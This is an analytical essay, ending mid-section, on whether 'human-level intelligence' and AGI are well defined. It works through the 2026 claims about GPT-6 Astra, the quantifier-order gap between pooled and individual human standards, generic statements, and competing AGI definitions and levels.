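# Human-level intelligence as a benchmark: is it well defined when few people meet it?

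## What "human-level" can mean

Researchers, companies and journalists most often judge artificial intelligence (AI) against human-level intelligence. A machine is at the human level if it performs as well as people do. A closely related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can handle the wide range of cognitive tasks people handle, from holding a conversation to planning a journey. Both terms leave open which people the machine has to match, and on which tasks. People's abilities vary widely, so the same machine can be at the human level under one interpretation and far from it under another.

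This became a public dispute in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer software as well as answer questions, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). In the fuller version that 吴 (2026) gives in Chinese in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, Huang counted only four years from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to Astra.

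Neither man said what would have counted against the claim. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, found no particular definition, test or threshold of evidence in either statement. Brockman more or less conceded this. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had not happened that way. People have their own definitions, he said, and either the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That forecast depends on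 each person's own definition, so it could come true even if no two of those people defined AGI the same way.

Huang had already announced AGI in March, when he claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. "General intelligence for certain tasks" is a strange notion, unless "AGI" means something like "as good as a person at this job". TechSpot also pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, which is a reason to want a test from Huang but doesn't show that he was wrong.

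OpenAI has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". He was also confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot. He thus compared Astra with both the full range of human abilities and those of a child. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

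### Benchmarks, baselines and percentiles

Claims about human-level intelligence usually rest on test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing systems. A human baseline is the set of scores that a sample of people get on the same tasks. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. The foundation compares the number of actions a machine takes with the number the median person takes. Astra took fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level, but the foundation still declined to call Astra AGI.

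A percentile shows where a score falls within a group. Someone who scores higher than 84 out of 100 people is at the 84th percentile of that group. A percentile is meaningful only when the group is specified. A chess player at the 50th percentile of tournament players would rank far higher among all adults, many of whom do not know the rules. The group used to define human-level performance is called the reference population, and a machine with the same score can pass or fail depending on who is in it.

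Anyone defining human-level intelligence must also choose which tasks to include. Walsh complained that ARC-AGI-3 covers one part of intelligence, the ability to cope with new problems efficiently, and leaves out many others. Generality is also separate from level of ability, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn from text to predict the next word), which were general but could barely put a sentence together. By some older definitions, which required only breadth, AGI arrived several years ago.

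Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", since nothing suggests that humans are the most intelligent things possible. He may well be right, but an arbitrary point still has to be specified before it can serve as a benchmark. Sea level is also arbitrary and changes throughout the day, so British surveyors measure heights from the average sea level at Newlyn, in Cornwall, between 1915 and 1921. No one has set a comparable reference point for intelligence.

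### Six readings

The phrase "can do what a human can do" has at least six possible meanings, and people who use it rarely say which one they intend.

- The floor: what nearly every healthy adult can do. Examples are recognising a friend's face, following a story told aloud, or finding the cups in a stranger's kitchen.
- The typical adult: what a person in the middle of the population can do. In a rich country this takes in reading a newspaper and driving a car, and leaves out reading an X-ray.
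- The specialist: what a trained person can do in his own field, so that the machine faces a radiologist over X-rays and a translator over contracts.
- The single outstanding person: everything that one particular gifted individual can do, with that individual's gaps left in.
- The pooled standard: what some person or other can do on each task, so that the machine has to match, on every task, whichever person is best at it.
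- Humankind together: what people achieve by dividing the work and handing down the results, such as a national railway or modern medicine.

Some of these meanings are less definite than they seem. The words "healthy" and "nearly" in the description of the floor exclude infants and the gravely ill, but whoever applies it must still decide whether to count people who never learned to read. What a typical adult can do depends on the country and the century. A comparison with humankind needs a time limit, because people took thousands of years to develop medicine.

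The word "can" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to what people do now or to what they could learn to do with teaching. For the moment it means the first.

### The order of the quantifiers

The pooled standard is the one that people most easily mistake for something else, and the mistake has an exact form. Write D(p, t) for "person p can do task t". Then compare two statements:

- For every task there is a person who can do it: ∀t ∃p D(p, t).
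- There is a person who can do every task: ∃p ∀t D(p, t).

The two statements differ only in the order of their quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). If one person can do every task, then for every task there is a person who can do it. The reverse does not follow, because when "for every task" comes first, the person may change from task to task. Similarly, the fact that every child has a mother does not imply that one woman is the mother of every child.

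A world with three people and three tasks is enough to show it.

| | Set a broken wrist | Tune a piano | Translate a Finnish contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | no | no |
| Omar | no | yes | no |
| Ines | no | no | yes |

Every column has a "yes", so for every task there is someone who can do it. No row has more than one, so nobody can do two of the tasks, let alone all three. Suppose someone builds a machine and asks what it must do to be at the human level in this small world.

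| Reading | What the machine must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | None of the tasks | No task is within everybody's reach |
| Typical adult, task by task | None of the tasks | Two people in three fail at each task |
| Typical adult, by total | Any one task | Each person manages exactly one |
| Specialist, in one field | The task in that field | Only that field's specialist is the rival |
| Single outstanding person | One task | Whoever is chosen can do only one |
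| Pooled standard | All three | Somebody can do each of them |
| Humankind together | All three, and any joint work | The three can also cooperate |

The typical adult has two rows in the table because the phrase covers two procedures. The first is to check, for each task separately, whether the median person can do it. The median person can do none of the tasks, so a machine that can do nothing counts as equal to a typical adult, even though every person in the table can do at least one task. This typical adult is a statistical composite and need not resemble any real person. The second procedure is to count the tasks each person can do and compare totals. The machine then has to do one task to match the typical adult, and it can be any of the three.

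The specialist reading can also turn into the pooled standard. A machine that sets wrists as well as Ruth has reached the specialist's level in one field. If a definition requires the machine to match each field's specialist, it sets the pooled standard, and the machine must again do all three tasks.

These standards can be stated as one rule. Let f(t) be the share of people who can do task t, and let θ (theta) be a threshold. The machine must do every task for which f(t) is at least θ. Setting θ at 95 per cent gives the floor, and setting it at 50 per cent gives the typical adult, task by task. Accepting any share above zero gives the pooled standard. Lowering the threshold can only add tasks, so a machine that meets the pooled standard also meets the other two. In the table, f(t) is one third for every task, so lowering θ from one half to one third changes the requirement from no tasks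 to all of them. The change would be less abrupt in a real population, but a small reduction in the share of people who must be able to do a task can still add a great many tasks.

The single outstanding person does not fit into this ordering. Everything she can do lies within the pooled standard, since she is one of the people in the pool. But she may read ancient Greek, which few people can, and be unable to drive, which most people can, so she is neither above nor below the typical adult overall. All these readings differ because people differ. If everyone could do exactly the same tasks, every column would be all "yes" or all "no", and the floor, the typical adult, the specialist, the single person and the pool would give the same list. Only the list for humankind would still differ, because it includes what people can do by working together.

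Walsh's two remarks fit together on this ladder. If nearly everybody can do a task, then somebody can. So if Astra fails at a trivial task that an eight-year-old manages, it has not matched all human cognitive capabilities. It has not matched the typical adult either, assuming the adult can still do what the child can. But if a machine passed every test an eight-year-old can pass, that would show very little about whether it could do the tasks higher up the ladder.

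Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster. So Goertzel can do everything the model can. For the model to be at his level, it would also have to be able to do everything he can. That may be true, but his remark doesn't support it.

The abilities of AI systems can be pooled too. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proposed proof, and that the company then used Astra to put it into a form a computer can check. The AGI Society pointed out that what several AI systems can do between them is not necessarily what Astra can do. Even if every task can be done by some AI system, there may be no single system that can do them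 all, just as the combined abilities of Ruth, Omar and Ines are not those of one person. A fair comparison would set one machine against one person, or the pool of machines against the pool of people. Much of the public argument instead sets one machine against the pool of people, or credits one machine with the achievements of all the machines.

### Where published definitions fall

Five published standards, in order from the least demanding people to the most, show how far apart the readings lie in practice.

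- Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which is a test of the floor.
- Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when a machine would "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which names the typical adult.
- OpenAI's Charter, its founding statement of principles from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is the specialist reading spread over most fields.
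- A formula that Wikipedia carried for years, that AGI can understand or learn "any intellectual task that a human being can", is the pooled standard if one takes it at its word.
- Katja Grace and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is the pooled standard with a condition on cost.

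Müller and Bostrom's wording cannot be taken quite literally. A typical human cannot do most professions, such as surgery or flying a plane, so a machine could match that human across most professions without being able to do them either. They presumably meant a typical member of each profession, and most of the experts who answered probably read it that way, but this changes the reference population from all adults to specialists such as surgeons and pilots. Grace and colleagues wrote of "machines" in the plural, so their definition also allows machines to pool their abilities.

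Reporters returned to the Charter's definition in September. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted it as the goal and wrote that OpenAI thought Astra likely marked its start. 吴 finds three conditions in the definition: the system must cover a broad range of work, perform better than people and act with a high degree of autonomy. The definition does not require consciousness or emotion.

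The word "most" in the Charter means the system need not outperform humans at every task, but it doesn't settle which "humans" the system must outperform. The people who do valuable work are mainly those who know how to do it, so the natural comparison is with working accountants and electricians. On that reading, no individual has ever met the definition, which raises the question of whether a definition of general intelligence should be allowed to exclude most people. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to occupations, hours of work or money paid, and a system might pass on one measure and fail on another. Johnson's more basic objection in Information Age was that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the standard could change while the machine stayed the same. That is a defect in a definition of intelligence, but less of one in a definition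 of economic effect, which may be what OpenAI chiefly wanted.

OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", is too ambiguous to classify. "Generally" could mean "in every respect" or "by and large", and "humans" could be any of the groups above. Percentile definitions are clearer about which humans they mean, because they have to name a reference population. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's scheme, which grades systems into levels by performance and breadth.

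### Why the choice goes unnoticed

Writers can switch between meanings of "human-level" without noticing. TechSpot's report on Huang first described AGI as the point at which AI can do "virtually anything at least as well as a human", and a few lines later as the ability to do a "broad range of intellectual tasks" at least as well as a human. "Virtually anything" covers much more than "a broad range", and "a human" could mean nearly anyone in both phrases. Readers probably didn't notice, because ordinary language lets people talk about kinds of things without giving numbers.

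Linguists call sentences of this sort generics. They attribute something to a kind without saying how many members of the kind have it, as in "tigers have stripes". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, in *Generics: Cognition and Acquisition* (2008), showed that the truth of such sentences depends only loosely on the numbers. No single percentage separates the true ones from the false. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only mature females do, but reject "ducks are female", although at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although about 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it.

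Leslie's explanation is that generics express a basic habit of generalising, which children have before they master words such as "all" and "most". We more readily generalise properties of a type that we expect to characterise a kind, such as an animal's way of reproducing, and properties that are striking, especially if they are dangerous. The nature of the exceptions also matters. People overlook drakes when they say "ducks lay eggs", because a drake merely fails to lay them. But drakes count against "ducks are female" because they have a competing property, being male.

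"Humans write symphonies" fits this pattern well, though it goes a little beyond Leslie's own examples. Hardly anyone has written a symphony, but the rest, like drakes, merely lack the trait and have no rival trait that would undermine the generalisation. We also consider making music characteristic of our species. So the sentence sounds true, and a speaker can sincerely assert it without knowing or guessing how many people can compose. Other theorists of generics explain "Ducks lay eggs" differently, some by hidden probabilities or by what is normal for a kind. But they all have to allow that such a sentence can be true even if most members of the kind lack the trait, which is the only point that matters here.

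The trouble starts when the generic becomes a premise. One common line of thought about machines goes like this:

1. Humans write symphonies.
2. So writing a symphony is something that a human can do.
3. A machine at the human level can do whatever a human can do.
4. So a machine at the human level can write a symphony.

The argument seems to work only if "a human" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. If the phrase means "some human or other", step 2 is true, because Mahler was a human, but step 3 then sets the pooled standard, which anyone who has not already chosen it is free to reject. If it means a typical person, step 3 is a reasonable account of the human level, but step 2 is false. The shift is easy to make because "a human can do it" can express either claim.

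Experiments suggest that this slide is common. Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg (2011), in *Do All Ducks Lay Eggs?*, found that adults agreed with statements like "all ducks lay eggs" roughly half the time. Many of them evidently knew that male ducks don't lay eggs, but still understood the statement as the generic "ducks lay eggs". Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman (2010), in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, used invented animals to rule out prior knowledge. Participants often accepted a generic after hearing that only some of the animals had the property, while others who heard only the generic estimated that nearly all the animals had it. Neither study was about AI or human abilities. Still, if people treat "humans" as they treat invented animals, a writer may say "humans can do this" because a gifted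 few can, and readers may conclude that nearly everyone can.

Alan Turing avoided the problem in the 1950 paper that introduced what is now called the Turing test. In the interview with Stratechery, Brockman admiringly recalled that Turing thought "intelligent" was too ill-defined to argue about and proposed a game instead. A judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The machine is compared with one person at a time, including that person's limitations. In Turing's sample answers, the machine declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It also takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong.

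## The argument that a definition of general intelligence must include most people

Turing's imagined machine gets its sum wrong and may still win the game, because an ordinary person could make the same mistake. Many later definitions of AGI are less forgiving. In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, attacked them in a post called *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*. Step by step, the argument is this:

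1. People are the standard examples of general intelligence.
2. A definition of general intelligence must include the standard examples.
3. A definition that requires a system to do whatever any human can do excludes nearly everyone.
4. So such a definition does not define general intelligence.

The argument is directed against the pooled standard, which demands even more than the post's author says. The author says it requires the abilities of a genius such as Einstein, but a machine with only Einstein's abilities would fail it, because it couldn't perform brain surgery and probably couldn't speak Finnish. The author does suggest in passing that perhaps nobody would qualify, since no one is world-class at everything.

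Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) share this starting point in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They treat humans as "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and a pocket calculator as a clear case of something without it, and they conclude that today's AI systems have general intelligence too. They mention the view that even people lack it, but set that view aside. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran picked out the assumption that people have general intelligence as the important step, and was not convinced that Turing would have made it.

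But "people are the standard examples" is a generic statement, like "ducks lay eggs", and doesn't specify how many people are examples. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *General intelligence* describes the thing to be explained as the extraordinary variety of human achievement in learned fields, compared with that of other animals. On that description, the standard example could be the species, which built railways and wrote symphonies, although most of its members did neither. The post's argument works only if the typical individual is also an example. That is plausible, since nobody denies general intelligence to a neighbour who has never discovered anything, but the post's critics prefer to read the statement as being about the species.

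### The charge of sleight of hand

The author also accuses people who set a genius-level bar of unintentionally misleading their listeners. They present AGI as the point when machines reach human level, but then require a machine to do anything that any human can do. Since current models are nowhere near that bar, they say AGI is a long way off. Their listeners conclude that machines are far below people, although nearly every listener would fail the same test.

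This complaint is fair against anyone who sets a very high bar and calls it "human-level". It doesn't apply to a writer who admits that the bar is very high and avoids that term.

A writer can also use the same trick in reverse, by defining AGI modestly, declaring that it has arrived, and relying on the alarm that readers attach to the word. In February 2026 the LessWrong post *AGI is Here* required a system to think, plan, achieve goals, and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can. Attempting a task is much easier than doing it. The author granted that this was only "minimum viable AGI", not what people had expected, and said in the comments that the aim was to wake some of them up. One reader replied that the title was bombastic and would make many people anxious for no good reason.

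### Baby, weak and strong AGI

The 2025 post proposes a ladder of terms in place of the single high bar, with "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) used for the upper rungs. Shane Legg, who proposed the term AGI to Goertzel, describes a similar ladder in Google DeepMind's 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

| Term in the post | What the system can do | Legg's nearest term |
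|---|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average | None |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as an average person, though it may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to go on learning | None |
| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer | Minimal AGI |
| Weak ASI | Match the best humans | Full AGI |
| Strong ASI | Far surpass the best humans | ASI |

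The author thought in 2025 that baby AGI had existed for at most two years and that weak AGI was almost here. Naming these stages had a partly practical purpose, since people may not notice how fast machines are approaching the first named milestone if it is far off.

Legg chose his minimal level for much the same reason as the one given in the post. If he set the bar lower, a machine that met it would still fail at things we expect of people, and if he set it much higher, many people would fail too. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports that he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. Two people who agree about the future could therefore name dates several years apart if one means minimal AGI and the other means full AGI, and Legg says he often finds this when he asks people about their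 forecasts.

Strong AGI and minimal AGI may themselves break the rule in the post's title. "Everything the average person can do" covers many skills, and a person who is average overall usually lacks some common one. Legg would first test the machine on a set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which he knows how people typically score, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. Few of the people whose scores set the standard would pass such a test. Baby AGI and weak AGI are less likely to break the rule, because they require a level of reasoning rather than a complete list of skills.

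### Must a definition include the standard examples?

The argument depends most on its second premise, that a definition must include the standard examples. This premise is usually sound. A definition of "bird" that left out sparrows, pigeons and robins would be wrong, because people have little besides such examples to check a definition against.

A standard example sometimes turns out not to belong. Ancient astronomers counted Venus as a conspicuous star, and their successors stopped doing so once they learned what stars are. But that change rested on a discovery, and it removed only a handful of examples while keeping thousands. A genius-level bar for general intelligence excludes almost everyone, and nobody who sets one has discovered that ordinary people lack general intelligence.

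Another weakness of the premise is that it can rule a definition out but can't show that one is right. For example, defining intelligence as having a pulse would include nearly everyone, but the definition would be useless. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible typed input, could in principle handle any task that a keyboard allows, and that nobody would call the table intelligent. In his view, how a system produces its answers matters as well as how good they are.

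A commenter under the LessWrong post attacked the premise directly, by turning the title around: if your AGI definition *includes* most humans, it sucks. The case for this has three steps of its own:

1. For years, "AGI" has named the machine that people expected to transform or endanger the world.
2. Everything interesting that humanity does is the work of people who can do what most cannot.
3. So a definition that most people meet picks out a machine without the consequences that made the word worth having.

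The history partly supports the first of these claims. Legg says he first meant AGI as the name of a field of study, at a time when a typical AI system did one thing, such as playing poker. People online soon began to ask when AGI would arrive, using the term for a kind of machine that nobody had defined. Some imagined a distant, transformative technology and so defined AGI by the transformation. Legg thinks a system with typical human abilities would be historically important but would not necessarily revolutionise anything. He later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and security, and had defined it by the kind of thinking people do in industry and similar work.

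The post's author answered that writers usually tie existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, to superintelligence rather than to AGI as such. The author cited *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. On this view, the critics already have a term for the machine they are worried about, artificial superintelligence (ASI).

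This overstates the history. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Position: Levels of AGI* that some people regard AGI as the point where extreme risks appear. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that many people worried about existential risk, Cotra included, had objected when the commentator Dean Ball called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI. Those who objected evidently think the term should mean something more.

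The term "superintelligence" doesn't fit perfectly either. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and Legg reserves "ASI" for systems far beyond what humans can reach. A machine that merely equals the best surgeon at surgery and the best chess player at chess does not greatly exceed human performance in either field. The author has a decent reply: such a machine would greatly exceed every individual overall, and if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), it would be about as dangerous as a stronger one. Even so, "weak ASI" is a proposed term for a level that Legg calls "full AGI".

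The critics' claim about the interesting things humanity does is true of theorems and symphonies, but much less true of nursing, farming or delivering parcels. A machine of average ability that a firm could copy a million times might change a great deal without having one original idea. A commenter under *AGI is Here* who preferred to define "transformative AI" by its effects listed four thresholds. Two of them, a remote worker who can do most office jobs and a replacement for a junior AI researcher, require only the ability of junior staff. Most people couldn't do the second job, so defining AI by its effects may well exclude them, though it needn't require genius.

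### Describing a word and setting a threshold

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of definition. A descriptive definition is a claim about how people already use a word, so it can be false. With a stipulative definition, the writer chooses how to use the word, and that choice can be useless or misleading but not false. For example, if a tax office defines a small business as one with fewer than fifty employees, nobody can refute the definition by pointing to a firm of sixty that seems small.

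Few writers on AGI say which kind of definition they are offering, but *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) presents its own as "a stipulation", chosen because it affects how engineers would design a system and because they can assess whether a system meets it. The paper also distinguishes human-like intelligence, which means thinking by processes comparable to people's, from human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do. Maudlin's look-up table is an objection to ignoring the processes, so raising or lowering the human-level bar wouldn't answer it.

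The rule that a definition must include the standard examples applies to descriptions. The post is therefore right about anyone who claims to say what general intelligence is, and about "human-level", which sounds like a description even when the writer has privately given it another meaning.

The critics are describing "AGI", which is a different expression from "general intelligence". It contains those words, but the meaning of a phrase can drift away from the meanings of its parts, as happened with "guinea pig". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, complains that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two meant the same thing. Suppose engineers built a machine that could do exactly what a particular postman in Leeds can do. It would be perverse to deny that the machine had general intelligence. It is far less obvious whether to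 call it AGI, because established usage supports both answers.

A writer may also set the bar to suit a purpose. An economist who wants to know when employers will have no reason to hire humans for anything needs something like the pooled standard, and the fact that no single worker meets it is not a flaw. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), takes a similarly practical view, saying that definitions help us identify important concepts and that people can call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if they want. That freedom has limits, though. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one. He asked that the new concept be exact, fruitful, reasonably simple, and similar enough to the old one to replace it in most contexts. A definition of general intelligence that nearly everyone fails can be exact and fruitful, but it can't replace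 the everyday concept when people talk about each other.

The choice of purpose also involves values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of AGI definitions, finds that they treat choices that are partly about values as technical matters, and it asks for explicit attention to the people they include or exclude.

### A month of training

The third premise, that the pooled standard excludes nearly everyone, is plainly true if "can do" means "can do today". One commenter under the LessWrong post thought this reading made the typical person too low a standard for AGI. Most people don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play at a rating of about 1000, roughly the strength of a casual player. The commenter proposed that AGI should perform every computer task at the level of the median human with one month of training.

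The amendment makes the standard harder for the machine to meet, because it adds everything an ordinary person could learn in four weeks. That might include simple bookkeeping or passable chess, but it does not include Finnish or reading X-rays. Ten years of training instead of a month would add most professions, so the length of training now largely determines how demanding the standard is, as the choice of population did before. Longer training closes the part of the gap between an ordinary person and an expert that comes from time spent, but it doesn't remove differences in talent, so the pooled standard would still exclude people however long they trained.

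The median person could reach the required level on any one task after a month of training, but it doesn't follow that they could reach it on all of them. Learning four hundred computer tasks at a month each would take more than thirty-three years, and the skills learned first would have faded long before the end. A machine that had to show all four hundred skills on the same afternoon would face a test that no human has ever passed, although the definition mentions only an ordinary person and a modest course of training.

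The post's author accepted the point about background knowledge and repaired the definition, perhaps without noticing this problem. In the revised version, the human gets appropriate training for the task, and the machine gets the same training if it needs it. A new system could not know an organisation's classified procedures, and neither could a new employee. The revised definition compares one learner with another, task by task, so nobody needs to have four hundred skills at once. It is also closer to the view of the researcher Steven Byrnes, whom several commenters cite, that AGI is about figuring out how to do things one doesn't yet know how to do.

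The drawback of this standard is that it is hard to measure what the median adult could do after proper training. Researchers would have to recruit people who didn't choose the subject, teach them for weeks, and rely on them to make an effort. Testing what the median adult can already do on a task takes about an hour.

### Clear from far off, disputed close up

Some writers accept that "AGI" has no agreed boundary and attribute this to how close the technology has come. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, another LessWrong post, compares the disagreement to planning a holiday in New York. From far away, everyone agrees to buy plane tickets, but as they get closer the travellers have to settle whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and then which show and which seats. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar comparison with a drive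 to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver in Chicago only has to head west, but by Oakland the passengers must say whether they meant Berkeley or San Jose.

This explains well how a term can be a useful guide for years and then stop being one. The inference in the post's title is weaker. One commenter replied that people also disagree a lot about what the Second Coming will look like, which is little evidence that it is near. Disagreement about what something is counts as evidence that it is near only if such disagreement is more likely when the thing is near than when it is far off. People also disagree about things that nobody has ever specified.

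Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, offered better evidence in 2026. By then, serious people had announced AGI at least three times, in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was a decade or more away. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related definitions. She thinks current systems are inside the cloud, since they meet some definitions and fall well short of others. This happened because AI's abilities rose unevenly. If they had risen evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, a machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner would drop the term and name particular milestones instead, such as AI that does all of its own research and development, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

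A commenter on *AGI is Here* borrowed a gentler version from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which hikers climb a mountain into cloud. Nobody can say which step took them into it, but this may not matter as long as they rope themselves together in time.

Philosophers distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because no particular hair makes the difference, though many people are clearly bald and many clearly are not. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, like "bank". Ord's cloud is vague, whereas "New York" is ambiguous between a city and a state, and drawing the city limits more carefully would not show which of the two a traveller meant.

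Borderline cases alone do not make a concept ill defined, since almost every concept outside mathematics has them. Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence can have clear examples without a bright line, and that any exact threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. But this defends "human-level" only against the charge of vagueness. The term is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the abilities of a typical adult, those of a specialist, or the pooled abilities of many people. These levels are far apart, so the claim that a machine is near the human level is unclear unless the speaker specifies which one is meant.

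One person in the *AGI is Here* discussion tried to remove the vagueness with a strict rule. Under it, the machine must beat half of the human participants on every task anyone has been able to define, and a single exception makes it narrow AI. Another person replied that people would soon find a few unimportant exceptions and be tempted to call the machine an AGI anyway. The rule is more precise than most, but it doesn't specify who the human participants are, and it changes whenever somebody defines a new task.

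### Does "human" name a fixed comparator?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) raises the more radical objection that "human" is not a fixed reference point. People differ in culture, upbringing, schooling and the tools they have. There is no standard mix of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to combine their abilities into one measure, and no set amount of time and equipment to allow them. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and can't serve as a definition of AGI.

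Majumdar replaces the human comparison with AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T the set of tasks, μ (mu) the weight of each task, Π (pi) the scoring rule, and B the budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. The main theorem is that the same system can count as AGI under one set of weights and fail under another. To prove this, Majumdar picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system then passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second.

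Less extreme weights can also change the result. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 at translation and 0.3 at navigation, and needs an average of 0.6. If translation has weight w and navigation has the rest, the average is 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w), which reaches 0.6 only when w is at least one half. A judge who cares mostly about translation passes the machine, and one who cares mostly about navigation fails it. Majumdar's full definition has nine conditions, not just an average, but it depends on the weights in the same way. Majumdar considers a claim of AGI that omits the weights undefined rather than false.

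Majumdar shows that there is no privileged human baseline, so anyone who calls a machine human-level must specify which people, which tasks and how much each counts, how to score them, and what time and tools each side may use. This doesn't rule out a definite baseline. A car's fuel consumption also depends on the mix of roads, speeds and loads, so regulators fixed a standard driving cycle, and buyers now use the results to compare cars. Variety among people doesn't prevent a comparison either. Adults differ in height, but their median height is a definite number once someone has specified which adults to include.

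Majumdar's proof doesn't establish the further claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI. One of the nine conditions, breadth, allows a system to fail on some share of the tasks, say 10 per cent. To make the system fail this condition, the proof adds a task that the system can't do and gives it more than 10 per cent of the weight, which is not a small change. If the system initially failed on 2 per cent of the tasks, any change that moved less than 8 per cent of the weight would leave it within the limit.

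The main proof also relies on a mix that nobody would propose as a test of general intelligence, since it gives all the weight to one task. Majumdar allows a claim to refer to a stated range of mixes instead of a single one, and with that allowance many ordinary judgements still hold. A pocket calculator is below the human level on any serious choice of people and tasks. A machine that met the pooled standard, with no more time or equipment than people get, would be at or above the human level on every such choice. GPT-6 Astra lies between the two, so the statement that it is human-level is neither true nor false until the speaker says which people and which tasks.

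## Why demanding every ability at once excludes almost everyone

One common way to say which tasks count is to list abilities and set a pass mark for each. If a machine has to pass every item, the list is an all-abilities standard. Even if ordinary people can reach each pass mark, far fewer people reach all of them, so the list can look less demanding than it is.

### Ten modest bars

Suppose a list has ten abilities and the pass mark for each is the median score, so half of all people pass each one. If the abilities are independent, meaning that a person's score on one doesn't help predict their scores on the others, then (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, pass all ten.

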